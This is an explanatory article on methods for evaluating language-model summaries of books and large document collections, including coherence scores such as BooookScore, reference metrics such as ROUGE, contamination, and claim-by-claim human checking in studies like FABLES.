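# Evaluating summaries of books and large document collections

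## Why summaries of very long sources are hard to grade

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarize a novel, a court file or a hundred research reports in minutes. Evaluating such a summary means judging how well it represents a very long text, the source. Researchers usually consider a source very long if it has more than 100,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process.

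A 120,000-token novel runs to about 90,000 words, so a 600-word summary has one word for every 150 in the book. A grader has to know whether each event in the summary took place, who did what to whom and why, and which of the novel's many events are essential. The grader can't learn any of this from the summary alone. Reading the novel takes six hours at 250 words a minute, and careful readers need longer. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) hired people to read whole books, which took them over 12 hours per book on average.

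The sizes in this example are realistic. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) worked with 26 books averaging 121,467 tokens and summaries averaging 594 tokens, or roughly 440 words. They considered it infeasible to have people read books of that length only to grade summaries. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that even people who have read the book grade from memory and struggle to judge fine details consistently.

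### Coherence, faithfulness and coverage

Researchers grade several qualities of a summary separately. Coherence is how well the summary makes sense on its own. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in the summary. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes.

Suppose a summary of a novel includes the sentence "Marta sells the family farm to her uncle Joren and takes the ferry to the mainland." The sentence is coherent because anyone can follow it. But in the novel, Marta never sells the farm. Joren forges her signature, and she finds out 200 pages later. The sentence is unfaithful, and a grader can't tell that from its wording. If Marta did sell the farm and most of the novel were about her brother's trial for murder, the sentence would be faithful, but a summary that devoted its 600 words to the farm and the ferry would fail on coverage.

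Wu and colleagues gave similar definitions to their labelers, the people they paid to write and rate summaries. Labelers rated coherence without considering the source. They lowered a summary's coverage rating if it left out important information or used words on small details. Since a longer summary can hold more, they judged each one by how well it used its length.

To check faithfulness, graders often break a summary into claims. A claim is one checkable statement, reworded so that it makes sense on its own. The sentence about Marta contains two: that she sells the farm to her uncle, and that she takes the ferry to the mainland. A human reader, a model judge, or an entailment model can then label each claim true or false. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a text or label a claim. An entailment model is trained for the narrower job of deciding whether one passage supports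 a given statement.

### Grading the graders

Graders make mistakes too, so researchers compare their labels with labels they trust, usually from people who know the source. Say that a set of summaries yields 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A model judge flags 8 claims as false, and 6 of those 8 really are. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that deserved the flag, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of false claims that it flagged, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

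F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that flagged all 100 claims would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, but an F1 of only 0.18.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most claims are faithful. The judge in the example labels 94 of the 100 claims correctly, but a judge that approved every claim without reading it would get 90 right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on faithful claims and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. The first judge is right on 88 of 90 faithful claims (97.8%) and 6 of 10 unfaithful ones (60%), so its balanced accuracy is 78.9%. The judge that approves everything gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, uses balanced accuracy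 as its main measure. The share of faithful claims in the example is close to that in real data. When Kim and colleagues tested automatic graders, 654 of their 723 claims (about 90%) were faithful.

### How models summarize a source this long

Which errors a grader should expect depends on how the summary came about. There are three common routes.

Hierarchical merging cuts the source into pieces, summarizes each piece, and then repeatedly merges the summaries until one is left. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it because their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They cut each book into about 200 pieces of about 600 tokens and summarized each piece in at most 128 tokens. Then they joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, summarized the result, and repeated the process, typically for three rounds of merging.

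A model that sees only 600 tokens of a novel can easily misread them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Without the rest of the chapter, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. Such mistakes carry into every later merge of the summaries, and labelers rated whole-book summaries clearly lower than those from any earlier step. Merging can also lose a theme. If a novelist builds up a resentment through dozens of small hints, each hint may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

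OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as practice for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. In training, labelers compared each partial summary only with its direct input, which was either a short stretch of the book or a series of lower-level summaries. Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. But because labelers did not check merged summaries against the book itself, a merged summary that accurately repeated a mistake from the level below would pass.

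Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested hierarchical merging on one novel with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and checked the output claim by claim. They found that 59.1% of the claims were correct, 27.3% contradicted the book, and 13.6% had no basis in it. A single prompt containing as much of the book as would fit did about as well (60.0% correct) and produced fewer contradictions (20.0%). When they supplied key sentences from the book at each merge, the correct share rose to 72.7%. One novel is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' explanation that a model merging summaries without access to the source cannot catch earlier errors.

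The second method, incremental updating, goes through the source in order and revises one running summary after each piece, compressing it whenever it grows too long. The model reads each piece alongside a summary of everything before it, which should help with plots that jump about in time, but it has to rewrite the same text dozens of times. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books by both methods. Their annotators marked 840 coherence errors in the summaries from incremental updating and 353 in those from hierarchical merging. The incrementally updated summaries were more detailed, however, and some annotators preferred them for that reason.

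The newest and simplest method is to put the whole source into one prompt, which is possible because some models now have context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) of a million tokens. This avoids having to join separate pieces. It also seems to work well on related tasks. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about full-length novels. When the book fitted into the context window, supplying all of it beat a multi-step search through the text by 4.4% on average.

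When a long source is given to a model in a single prompt, the model often makes good use of the beginning and end but neglects the rest, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports this pattern for every base model tested, although the evidence that belonged in the summaries was mostly spread evenly through the sources. The order of documents in a collection can also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect and found that the summaries could favor whichever group came first. A grader who checks only the claims in such a summary may find that they are all true and not notice that another group's tweets are missing.

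### Comparison with a reference summary

Graders traditionally avoid reading the source by comparing the new summary with a reference summary, a human-written one that serves as the standard. Software can do this in a fraction of a second. The best-known measure, ROUGE, counts overlap in wording. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

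If the reference summary is "Joren cheats Marta out of the farm," a summary with the roles reversed, "Marta cheats Joren out of the farm," scores 100% on ROUGE-1 because it uses the same seven words. It also scores 50% on ROUGE-2 because three of its six word pairs match. Joren is Marta's uncle, so "Her uncle swindles her and gets the land" is correct, but it scores 13% on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2 because the only word it shares with the reference is "the."

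Books make this weakness worse, and few have reference summaries to compare against. *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) paired public-domain books from Project Gutenberg with summaries from online study guides. According to Chang and colleagues, it was still the only public dataset for book-length summarization two years later. It has 405 book-level pairs from 217 titles, while CNN/DailyMail, a popular dataset of news summaries, has 311,971 pairs.

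Kryściński and colleagues found that different study guides' summaries of the same book or chapter agreed in content but had little wording in common. If one of them served as the reference, the others would get low ROUGE scores, although a student could use any of them. They called ROUGE inadequate for this material. They also tried BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words and so can give credit for synonyms. On its scale from -1 to 1, no model they tested scored above 0.074 on whole books. Human raters scored the fluency and coherence of book summaries, but rated relevance and factuality only for summaries of single paragraphs, because the longer sources would have taken too long to read.

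Wu and colleagues' system reached a ROUGE-1 score of 43.2 at best on BookSum, against 39.5 for the best earlier model. The highest score, 46.6, came from an "extractive oracle", a program that copies out the sentences of the novel that best match the reference summary. This is a reason to distrust the measure, since single sentences from a novel mostly describe small details and a string of them makes a poor summary.

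Human ratings of the same system were less encouraging. Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and about 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries scored well below the human-written ones. Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. They also found that it missed the point of a book, as in one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

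A summary can score well on an automatic measure that checks it against the source and still miss the story. Ou and Lapata scored summaries of novels with AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a text, and with PRISMA, which compares the facts in a summary with those in a reference. One version of their system, which worked from passages of the book instead of partial summaries, had the best AlignScore (78.4) and the worst PRISMA score (21.8) of the nine systems they compared when it used the larger Llama model. Ou and Lapata read some summaries from this family of systems and found that they dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. According to *LongNovel*, AlignScore and similar tools also often miss errors in summaries of long sources because they work on short stretches of text.

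### Books that models already know

The remaining difficulty is contamination, which means that a test's sources or answers are in a model's training data. BookSum consists of famous books and their study guides, both of which are widely available online. A model that has learned a study guide can summarize the book without using the text it is given.

*Speak, Memory* (2023) describes a way to find out which books a model knows. The model is given a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains only one name, which is blanked out, and has to supply the name. General knowledge of English is almost no help. Chang and colleagues report that many of the books in BookSum's test set are among those GPT-4 has memorized best. They also gave GPT-4 the opening words of several BookSum reference summaries, and it completed them, so it had in effect memorized those summaries, which are the ones used for grading.

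Models memorize some books far more than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, though there were exceptions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short snippet of its opening.

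A model can be familiar with a book without being able to recite it, and this is more common than being able to recite it. For their test on novels, Du and colleagues generated 11,584 questions, then removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This filter and two others left 1,124 questions, with this one removing most of the rest. As early as 2021, Wu and colleagues found that a model's summaries included prior knowledge. They renamed many characters in a *Harry Potter* book, and the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy.

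Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested how well models can summarize a book without being given its text. They used 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, and two models with million-token context windows, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from the title and author alone, and five from the full text without the title or author. For the full-text summaries, it was told to ignore anything it already knew about the book. A model judge then compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text, 25 pairs per book, and decided which was more complete. A pair scored 1 if the summary from memory won, 0 for a tie and -1 if the summary from the text won, so each book's total lies between -25 and 25.

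The text won on average, whichever model wrote and whichever judged, and many of the totals for single books were below -20. Four books broke the pattern:

- *Ulysses* had positive totals in most set-ups, meaning that the summaries from memory did better.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book at close to half a million words, scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.
- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, and between -3 and -25 when GPT-4.1 did. Gemini's summaries of the full *Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete, which explains part of this.

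The two models that wrote the summaries also judged them, and GPT-4.1 favored the summaries from memory more than Gemini did. Fu and colleagues read a sample of the summaries for the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges, but they report no such check for the other 21. More fundamentally, the judges never saw the books. Their prompt asked which summary was more complete, so an invented episode could count in a summary's favor, and the study did not test faithfulness. A model also probably cannot ignore what it knows about *Pride and Prejudice* just because a prompt tells it to, so the summaries "from the text" probably draw on memory too. Even with these reservations, a good grade on a summary of a classic is weak evidence that the model used the text.

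Later studies therefore mostly use newly published books, but new books have no study guides. Chang and colleagues found no summary online for any of their 100 books. Grading then has to be reference-free, meaning that it works without a human-written summary to compare against. If reading the books is also impractical, grading has to be source-free too, meaning that the grader sees only the summary.

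## Scoring coherence from the summary alone

Coherence is the one quality a grader can judge without the source. A summary that refers to "the trial" before mentioning an arrest will confuse readers regardless of whether the novel contains a trial. The simplest way to measure coherence is to ask people to rate it from 1 to 5, as Kryściński and colleagues did for their book and chapter summaries.

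Coherence ratings are unreliable for long summaries. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had three crowdworkers rate the coherence of each of 100 model-written summaries, each more than 500 words long. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowdworkers who rated short news summaries. The ratings also depended more on grammar and other language errors than on gaps in the story, and hardly at all on abrupt changes of scene.

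Goyal and colleagues therefore asked annotators to go through a summary a few sentences at a time and label each faulty passage with one of seven error types. Four types concern the story: a character who appears without introduction, a reference to something the reader hasn't been told about, an abrupt change of scene, and a contradiction. The others are repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns. In one GPT-3 summary, Miss Manette wants to travel to France to find her father, and the next paragraph opens in a courtroom where a "Mr. Darnay" is accused of treason. Annotators marked the change of scene and asked who Mr. Darnay was.

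Agreement among crowdworkers rose to 0.69 when they were asked only whether a short segment contained a coherence error. Goyal and colleagues collected about 9,600 marks on 160 summaries and found roughly 30 coherence errors in each summary. They also trained a model to find the errors automatically. But they declined to turn the marks into a score, because the seriousness of an error depends on what the summary is for, and they warned against comparing total error counts. A year later, Chang and colleagues, including Goyal, produced a score called BooookScore.

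### Eight types of error in GPT-4's summaries

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books, mostly novels with some memoirs and histories, which averaged 190,000 tokens. Four freelance proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books without seeing the books themselves, highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about each passage they highlighted. Annotating a summary took about half an hour and cost $15.

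Chang and colleagues sorted the resulting 1,193 marks into eight types. They did not rely on the SNaC list, which reflected the mistakes of older models. Two of their types, causal omission and salience, are not on that list.

| Error type | What confuses the reader | Errors per 100 sentences, incremental updating | Errors per 100 sentences, hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object lacks context, such as an unexplained "mysterious man" | 7.30 | 3.71 |
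| Event omission | An event lacks key details, such as what became of a woman the hero set out to find | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The summary repeats itself | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
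| Language | The grammar is wrong or the wording ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The three kinds of omission make up about 65% of the errors in the incrementally updated summaries and 57% in the merged ones. An omission here means only that the summary mentions something without explaining it, so the proofreaders would have had nothing to mark if the summary had never mentioned the mysterious man.

### Computing the score

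BooookScore uses a model judge in place of the proofreaders. In the 2023 experiments the judge was GPT-4, and it worked through a summary as follows:

1. Software splits the summary into sentences.
2. For each sentence, the judge receives the definitions of the eight error types, two example summaries with 42 annotated sentences, the whole summary and the sentence in question.
3. The judge either answers "No confusion" or writes a question about the sentence and names the type of error.
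4. The score is the share of sentences that got the answer "No confusion".

BooookScore = sentences marked "No confusion" / all sentences in the summary

If a summary has 24 sentences and the judge flags 3 of them, the score is 21/24 = 0.875. Chang and colleagues multiply their results by 100, which makes this 87.5. A summarization system's score is the average of the scores of all its summaries.

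A flagged sentence counts once, however many questions the judge asks about it, because people and models both tend to ask several questions about the same problem. All error types count equally, so an awkward preposition lowers the score as much as an important event left unexplained. Chang and colleagues chose not to weight the error types because they considered the relative importance of most of them ill-defined.

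Since the score is a proportion, adding sentences that say very little can raise it. Six clear but empty sentences about family and resilience would raise the example's score to 27/30, or 0.90, unless the judge objected to the padding. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to write such sentences. However, Chang and colleagues found no relation between length and score among 100 incrementally updated summaries by GPT-4.

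Chang and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 annotate a whole summary at once, which would have been much cheaper. It generated too many trivial questions, and its annotations agreed poorly with people's. The researchers have since added a version of the software that processes sentences in batches, but their validation figures are for the original sentence-by-sentence method.

### How reliable are the flags?

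To validate the marks, Chang and colleagues gave each of the same four proofreaders marks on 25 books that they had not annotated, with GPT-4's marks and human ones mixed together and unlabeled. The proofreaders agreed with 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. These figures include partial agreement, where a proofreader found the passage confusing but thought the question about it was poor, for instance because the summary answered it elsewhere. By this measure, GPT-4's marks were about as good as a proofreader's.

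When Chang and colleagues calculated the score from the human marks, they got 82.1 for incremental updating and 89.4 for hierarchical merging, compared with 82.4 and 90.8 from GPT-4's marks. The scores are close, but they cover only two systems, both of which used GPT-4 to write the summaries. GPT-4 flagged more omissions than the proofreaders did but fewer repetitions and language errors, and it sometimes labeled other problems as omissions. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown by error type.

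The validation covers precision only. Measuring recall would have required a complete list of the errors in each summary, but only one proofreader had read each summary. If 6 of the 24 sentences in the earlier example are confusing and the judge flags only 3 of those, its precision is 100%, but the summary scores 0.875 instead of 0.75.

Human marks can't fill this gap, because people miss many errors too. When Goyal and colleagues compared single crowdworkers with two others, the single worker found 71% of the unintroduced characters, but only 36% of the abrupt scene changes and 17% of the unexplained references. The proofreaders' scores of 82.1 and 89.4 are therefore probably too high. Chang and colleagues reply that a score can rank systems correctly even if the judge misses some errors, and cite work by Krishna and colleagues in support. This is plausible if the judge misses a similar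 share of errors in every system's summaries, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

One way to test the judge would be to plant errors in good summaries and count how many it finds. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) includes a diagnostic test of whether a different metric responds specifically to coherence. Fine-grained errors in how parts of a text relate to each other remained harder for that metric to detect than global errors.

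### What the score showed in 2023

Chang and colleagues used BooookScore to compare five models of the time. They varied the summarizing method and the chunk size, the length of the pieces they cut each book into.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
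| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | failed |

With small chunks, merging scored 6.6 to 17.2 points higher than updating for every model that could do both. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the harder instructions for updating, which require the model to decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. An average book in their collection takes about 93 such steps with 2,048-token chunks but three with 88,000-token chunks, and at the larger size Claude 2 no longer scored lower with updating than with merging. Larger chunks made no clear difference to merging.

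Small differences in the table mean little. When Chang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 100 summaries from one GPT-4 system, the average score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the order of GPT-4 and Claude 2 under hierarchical merging is uncertain. LLaMA 2's low score, however, matches an obvious fault. In its summaries, 36.1% of three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 9.0% or less for every other system. It also could not do incremental updating, and instead copied text from the book until it ran out of room.

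BLANC and SUPERT, two older metrics that need no human-written reference, were less useful even though they use the source. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words blanked out of the source. SUPERT compares the summary with a stand-in for a reference summary, which it builds from the source. On the merged summaries, Chang and colleagues got BLANC scores between 0.013 and 0.025 and SUPERT scores between 0.345 and 0.384, and they considered the differences almost negligible. Both metrics ranked LLaMA 2 last, but they also ranked Claude 2 with large chunks below GPT-3.5 Turbo, which contradicted what Chang and colleagues saw when they read the summaries. SUPERT gave its highest score to Mixtral.

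### False summaries with high scores

BooookScore's main weakness is that its judge receives only the summary and can't check it against the book. Suppose a summary of the novel about Marta and her uncle contains the sentences "Joren forges Marta's signature and sells the farm. Marta finds out years later and confronts Joren." If the two names are swapped throughout the summary, Marta forges the signature and Joren confronts her. The new version is just as easy to follow, so the score should stay the same, even though the summary now blames the wrong person.

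Chang and colleagues did not run this test, and there would be exceptions in practice, such as when the judge knows the novel from its training data or a leftover "he" or "her" no longer fits. In general, though, a false statement lowers the score only if it confuses the reader or contradicts something else in the summary. Chang and colleagues found factual errors in summaries from every configuration they examined, including summaries that misstated a character's parentage in *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda.

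A model judge can also miss a contradiction that is visible in the summary. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models can detect plot holes, defined as contradictions of facts a story has already established, and reports critical gaps in their understanding of narrative. The tests used stories, and a summary gives a judge less text to track, but the task is similar to finding what BooookScore calls an inconsistency.

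Missing content is even harder to detect from the summary alone. With large chunks, Claude 2 left out the first generation's entire story in *A History of Burning*, yet its large-chunk summaries averaged over 90 for coherence with both methods. Readers who don't know that the first generation exists won't ask about it. UMass Amherst NLP, the research group behind the score, says on its *book summarization* page that measuring only coherence is a major limitation, and presents *FABLES*, by Kim and colleagues, as an attempt to fill the gap.

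### Coherence and readers' preferences

A coherence score could still be a useful stand-in for overall quality if readers preferred the more coherent summaries. Chang and colleagues checked this with 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, each containing one merged and one updated summary. The four proofreaders compared them without knowing which was which. They preferred the merged summary for structure in 59 pairs and the updated one in 35, with 6 ties. For logic, they preferred the merged summary in 53 pairs and the updated one in 38. For level of detail, they preferred the updated summary in 83 pairs and the merged one in 11.

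Overall, the proofreaders preferred merged summaries to updated ones by 54 to 44, with 2 ties. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. GPT-4's merged summaries had scored between 6.6 and 8.4 points higher on BooookScore than its updated ones, depending on chunk size, so a sizable lead in score came with a very slight lead in preference, if any. Chang and colleagues also report that preferences between individual summaries did not correlate with the score.

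The definition of omission helps to explain this. A detailed summary has more characters and events to explain, and each missing explanation counts as an error. A vaguer summary avoids this risk. The score can therefore penalize a summary for detail that some readers want, and a developer who trained a model to maximize the score might get summaries that read smoothly but lack detail.

### Costs and use with newer models

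The method does save money and time. In 2023, scoring a summary with GPT-4 cost about $3 to $8, compared with $15 and half an hour of work for a proofreader. Chang and colleagues estimate that the metric saved them $15,000 and 500 hours. It was still expensive for an automatic metric. Writing 100 merged summaries with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $30, and scoring them cost $380.

A second advantage is that the judge doesn't need the book. Copyright prevented Chang and colleagues from publishing the 100 books they used, but they could release the summaries and annotations, which anyone can rescore. Researchers can also switch to new books every year, which limits contamination. Every flag comes with a question, so a developer can see the reason for it.

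The software now accepts other models as judges, but each new judge would need its own validation, because the 78.2% precision is for one version of GPT-4 with one prompt. GPT-4 also graded its own summaries along with those of other models. It scored Claude 2's summaries slightly above its own under hierarchical merging, which suggests that any bias toward its own writing was not large. Chang and colleagues still suggest that a pool of different judges could reduce such biases.

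There seem to be no published BooookScores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether the score still separates the best ones. Even in 2023, a score of 91.1 left little room for improvement. At that score, the judge was flagging about 9 sentences in 100, and if one flag in five is mistaken, about 2 of those 9 were false alarms. Better models could easily differ by less than that. Newer papers may also use the name for something other than the score. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) uses "BooookScore method" to mean the hierarchical merging procedure, which it tests as a remedy for invented content.

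Some studies still give a whole summary a single rating. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), model judges grade the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. The most relevant recent evidence also comes from such ratings. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of their five datasets, *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2025), consists of Chinese novels. Three crowdworkers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

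The human summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a five-point scale. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on faithfulness and informativeness. The crowdworkers also ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. A test of coherence alone would therefore have ranked two of the models above the human writers, even though the crowdworkers preferred the human summaries. Liu and colleagues averaged the rating gaps over all five datasets, most of which are not books, so the gaps for novels may differ in size.

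Experts who read long AI-written research reports also seem to find other faults more important than incoherence. For *Thomson* (2026), a project that grades such reports, experts looked at 72 examples from four models and chose the quality that mattered most to their overall impression. The resulting weights were about 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for coherence. They often chose the quality with the most damaging flaws, so coherence's low weight probably means that incoherence was rarely a report's main problem.

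## Human readers checking a summary claim by claim

A coherence score doesn't measure whether a summary is true, so someone who knows the source has to check it. Researchers often skip this step. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries. In 62%, the researchers used no human graders, and in another 11% they used them only for short summaries. In twenty papers, researchers said that grading long summaries by hand was slow, difficult or expensive, although the sources in the surveyed datasets averaged at most about 7,600 words.

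The 44 papers that did use human graders had weaknesses too. Graders judged each summary as a whole in 37 of them and judged smaller parts in only 6. In 33 papers, more than one person graded each summary, but only 12 reported how well the graders agreed.

### From whole summaries to clauses

Suppose a summary of the novel about Marta has 20 clauses, and its only mistake is saying that Marta sells the farm herself. One grader might rate its faithfulness at 95 out of 100 because 19 clauses are right. Another might give it 50 because the plot depends on the sale being forged. These two graders agree on the facts but not on how to score them. A third might miss the mistake and give the summary 100.

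Krishna and colleagues tested whether smaller units help, using 120 summaries. Some were of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, from a dataset called SQuALITY, and the others were of biomedical articles from PubMed. Three people rated each summary as a whole. For the second method, Krishna and colleagues cut the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses, and three people judged whether each unit was faithful. The score is the share of units that pass:

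faithfulness score = units judged faithful / all units in the summary

Graders disagreed less when they scored smaller units than when they rated whole summaries. For the stories, the standard deviation of their scores (the typical distance from their average) fell from 18.5 to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. For the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the models could not copy long phrases from the article.

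Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because the scores of two graders who disagree about one clause in 20 differ by only 5 points, while their overall ratings can be much further apart. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different graders. The clause-level scores still separated the summarization systems, ranking them in the same order as the whole-summary ratings and estimating each system's quality more precisely.

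### Two ways to save time

Judging every clause takes longer than giving one rating, so Krishna and colleagues calculated how the results would have changed if each grader had judged only a random half of the clauses. They compared the resulting ranking of the summaries with the ranking from the full results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, but the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer produced more disagreement than a single overall rating.

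The shortcut works less well for good summaries. If one of a summary's 24 claims is false, a grader who checks 12 has an even chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it did not affect the systems they tested, which made many errors.

They also tried highlighting the passages of a story that seemed relevant to each unit. Graders judged 100 units, half of which contained planted errors. They were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with them. Software-generated highlights saved time on the first five units of a summary (85 seconds per unit instead of 116) but not overall. Graders said they had to read the whole story anyway, and they searched it for keywords before rejecting a statement. With a novel, that reading takes most of the effort.

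### Do graders overlook single errors?

Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source supports every statement in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They used four benchmarks of short summaries, each with one human label for the whole summary, and had five model judges label every sentence 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). Then they combined the sentence labels in two ways. For a summary with the labels 1, 1 and 0:

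minimum = 0, so one bad sentence makes the summary unfaithful

mean = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, so the summary is mostly faithful

If people applied the strict rule, their labels should match the minimum more closely than the mean. On two benchmarks, they matched the mean more closely with sentence labels from any of the five judges. On the other two, they did so with labels from three of the five. The differences were modest. With the largest judge on the largest benchmark, human labels had a correlation of 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

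Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found that every judge's error rate was low enough for the comparison to hold. They also looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. In a sample of these, a human reviewer agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful.

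It is uncertain how strong this bias is for book summaries. The benchmark summaries averaged two to eight sentences, and the benchmark with the longest summaries gave one of the two mixed results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people under a heavy workload rely on a general impression instead of checking each statement, which is more tempting when the summary is of a novel. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis within sentences, human labels again matched the mean more closely. A grader can therefore overlook an error even in a single sentence that makes several claims.

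### How *FABLES* worked

*FABLES*, by Kim and colleagues, applied claim-by-claim checking to whole books. It avoided most of the cost of reading by using people who had already read the books for pleasure. The work had five steps:

1. Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. All of them said they had read at least one English-language book published in 2023 or 2024. The researchers bought electronic copies of 26 books that they listed.
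2. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging in February 2024, which produced 130 summaries.
3. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, or about 24 per summary.
4. Someone who had read the book labeled each claim, gave reasons where needed and copied out passages as evidence.
5. The same person commented on each summary as a whole, including omissions, misplaced emphasis and events in the wrong order.

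The selection includes two novels that are older than planned, which the paper's list dates to 2020 and 2022. It also includes one work of nonfiction, David Grann's *The Wager*. Twelve of the 26 books are at least partly romances, so the results may not hold for other genres.

Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to limit each claim to two sentences, to use names instead of pronouns and to give the time, place and cause where possible. For example, Claude 3 Opus's summary of Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* begins with a sentence about Iris Winnow, an aspiring writer who works at a newspaper and competes with Roman Kitt for a columnist's job. GPT-4 split this sentence into two claims, one about the newspaper and one about the competition.

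Kim and colleagues checked 100 claims and traced all of them back to the summaries. In a separate check of 20 summaries, 3.8% of the sentences had no matching claim, and most of those were generic remarks. The claims also left out some smaller details. For example, neither claim about Iris mentions that she is an aspiring writer. Another list includes the item "Dacre, the god of the Underlings", which isn't a statement. It probably became a separate item because the summary had a dash before it, and the software used dashes to separate claims.

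Readers chose one of four labels:

- *Faithful* means that the claim accurately reflects the book.
- *Unfaithful* means that it misrepresents the book.
- *Partial support* means that the book supports only part of it.
- *Can't verify* means that the reader could not determine whether it is true.

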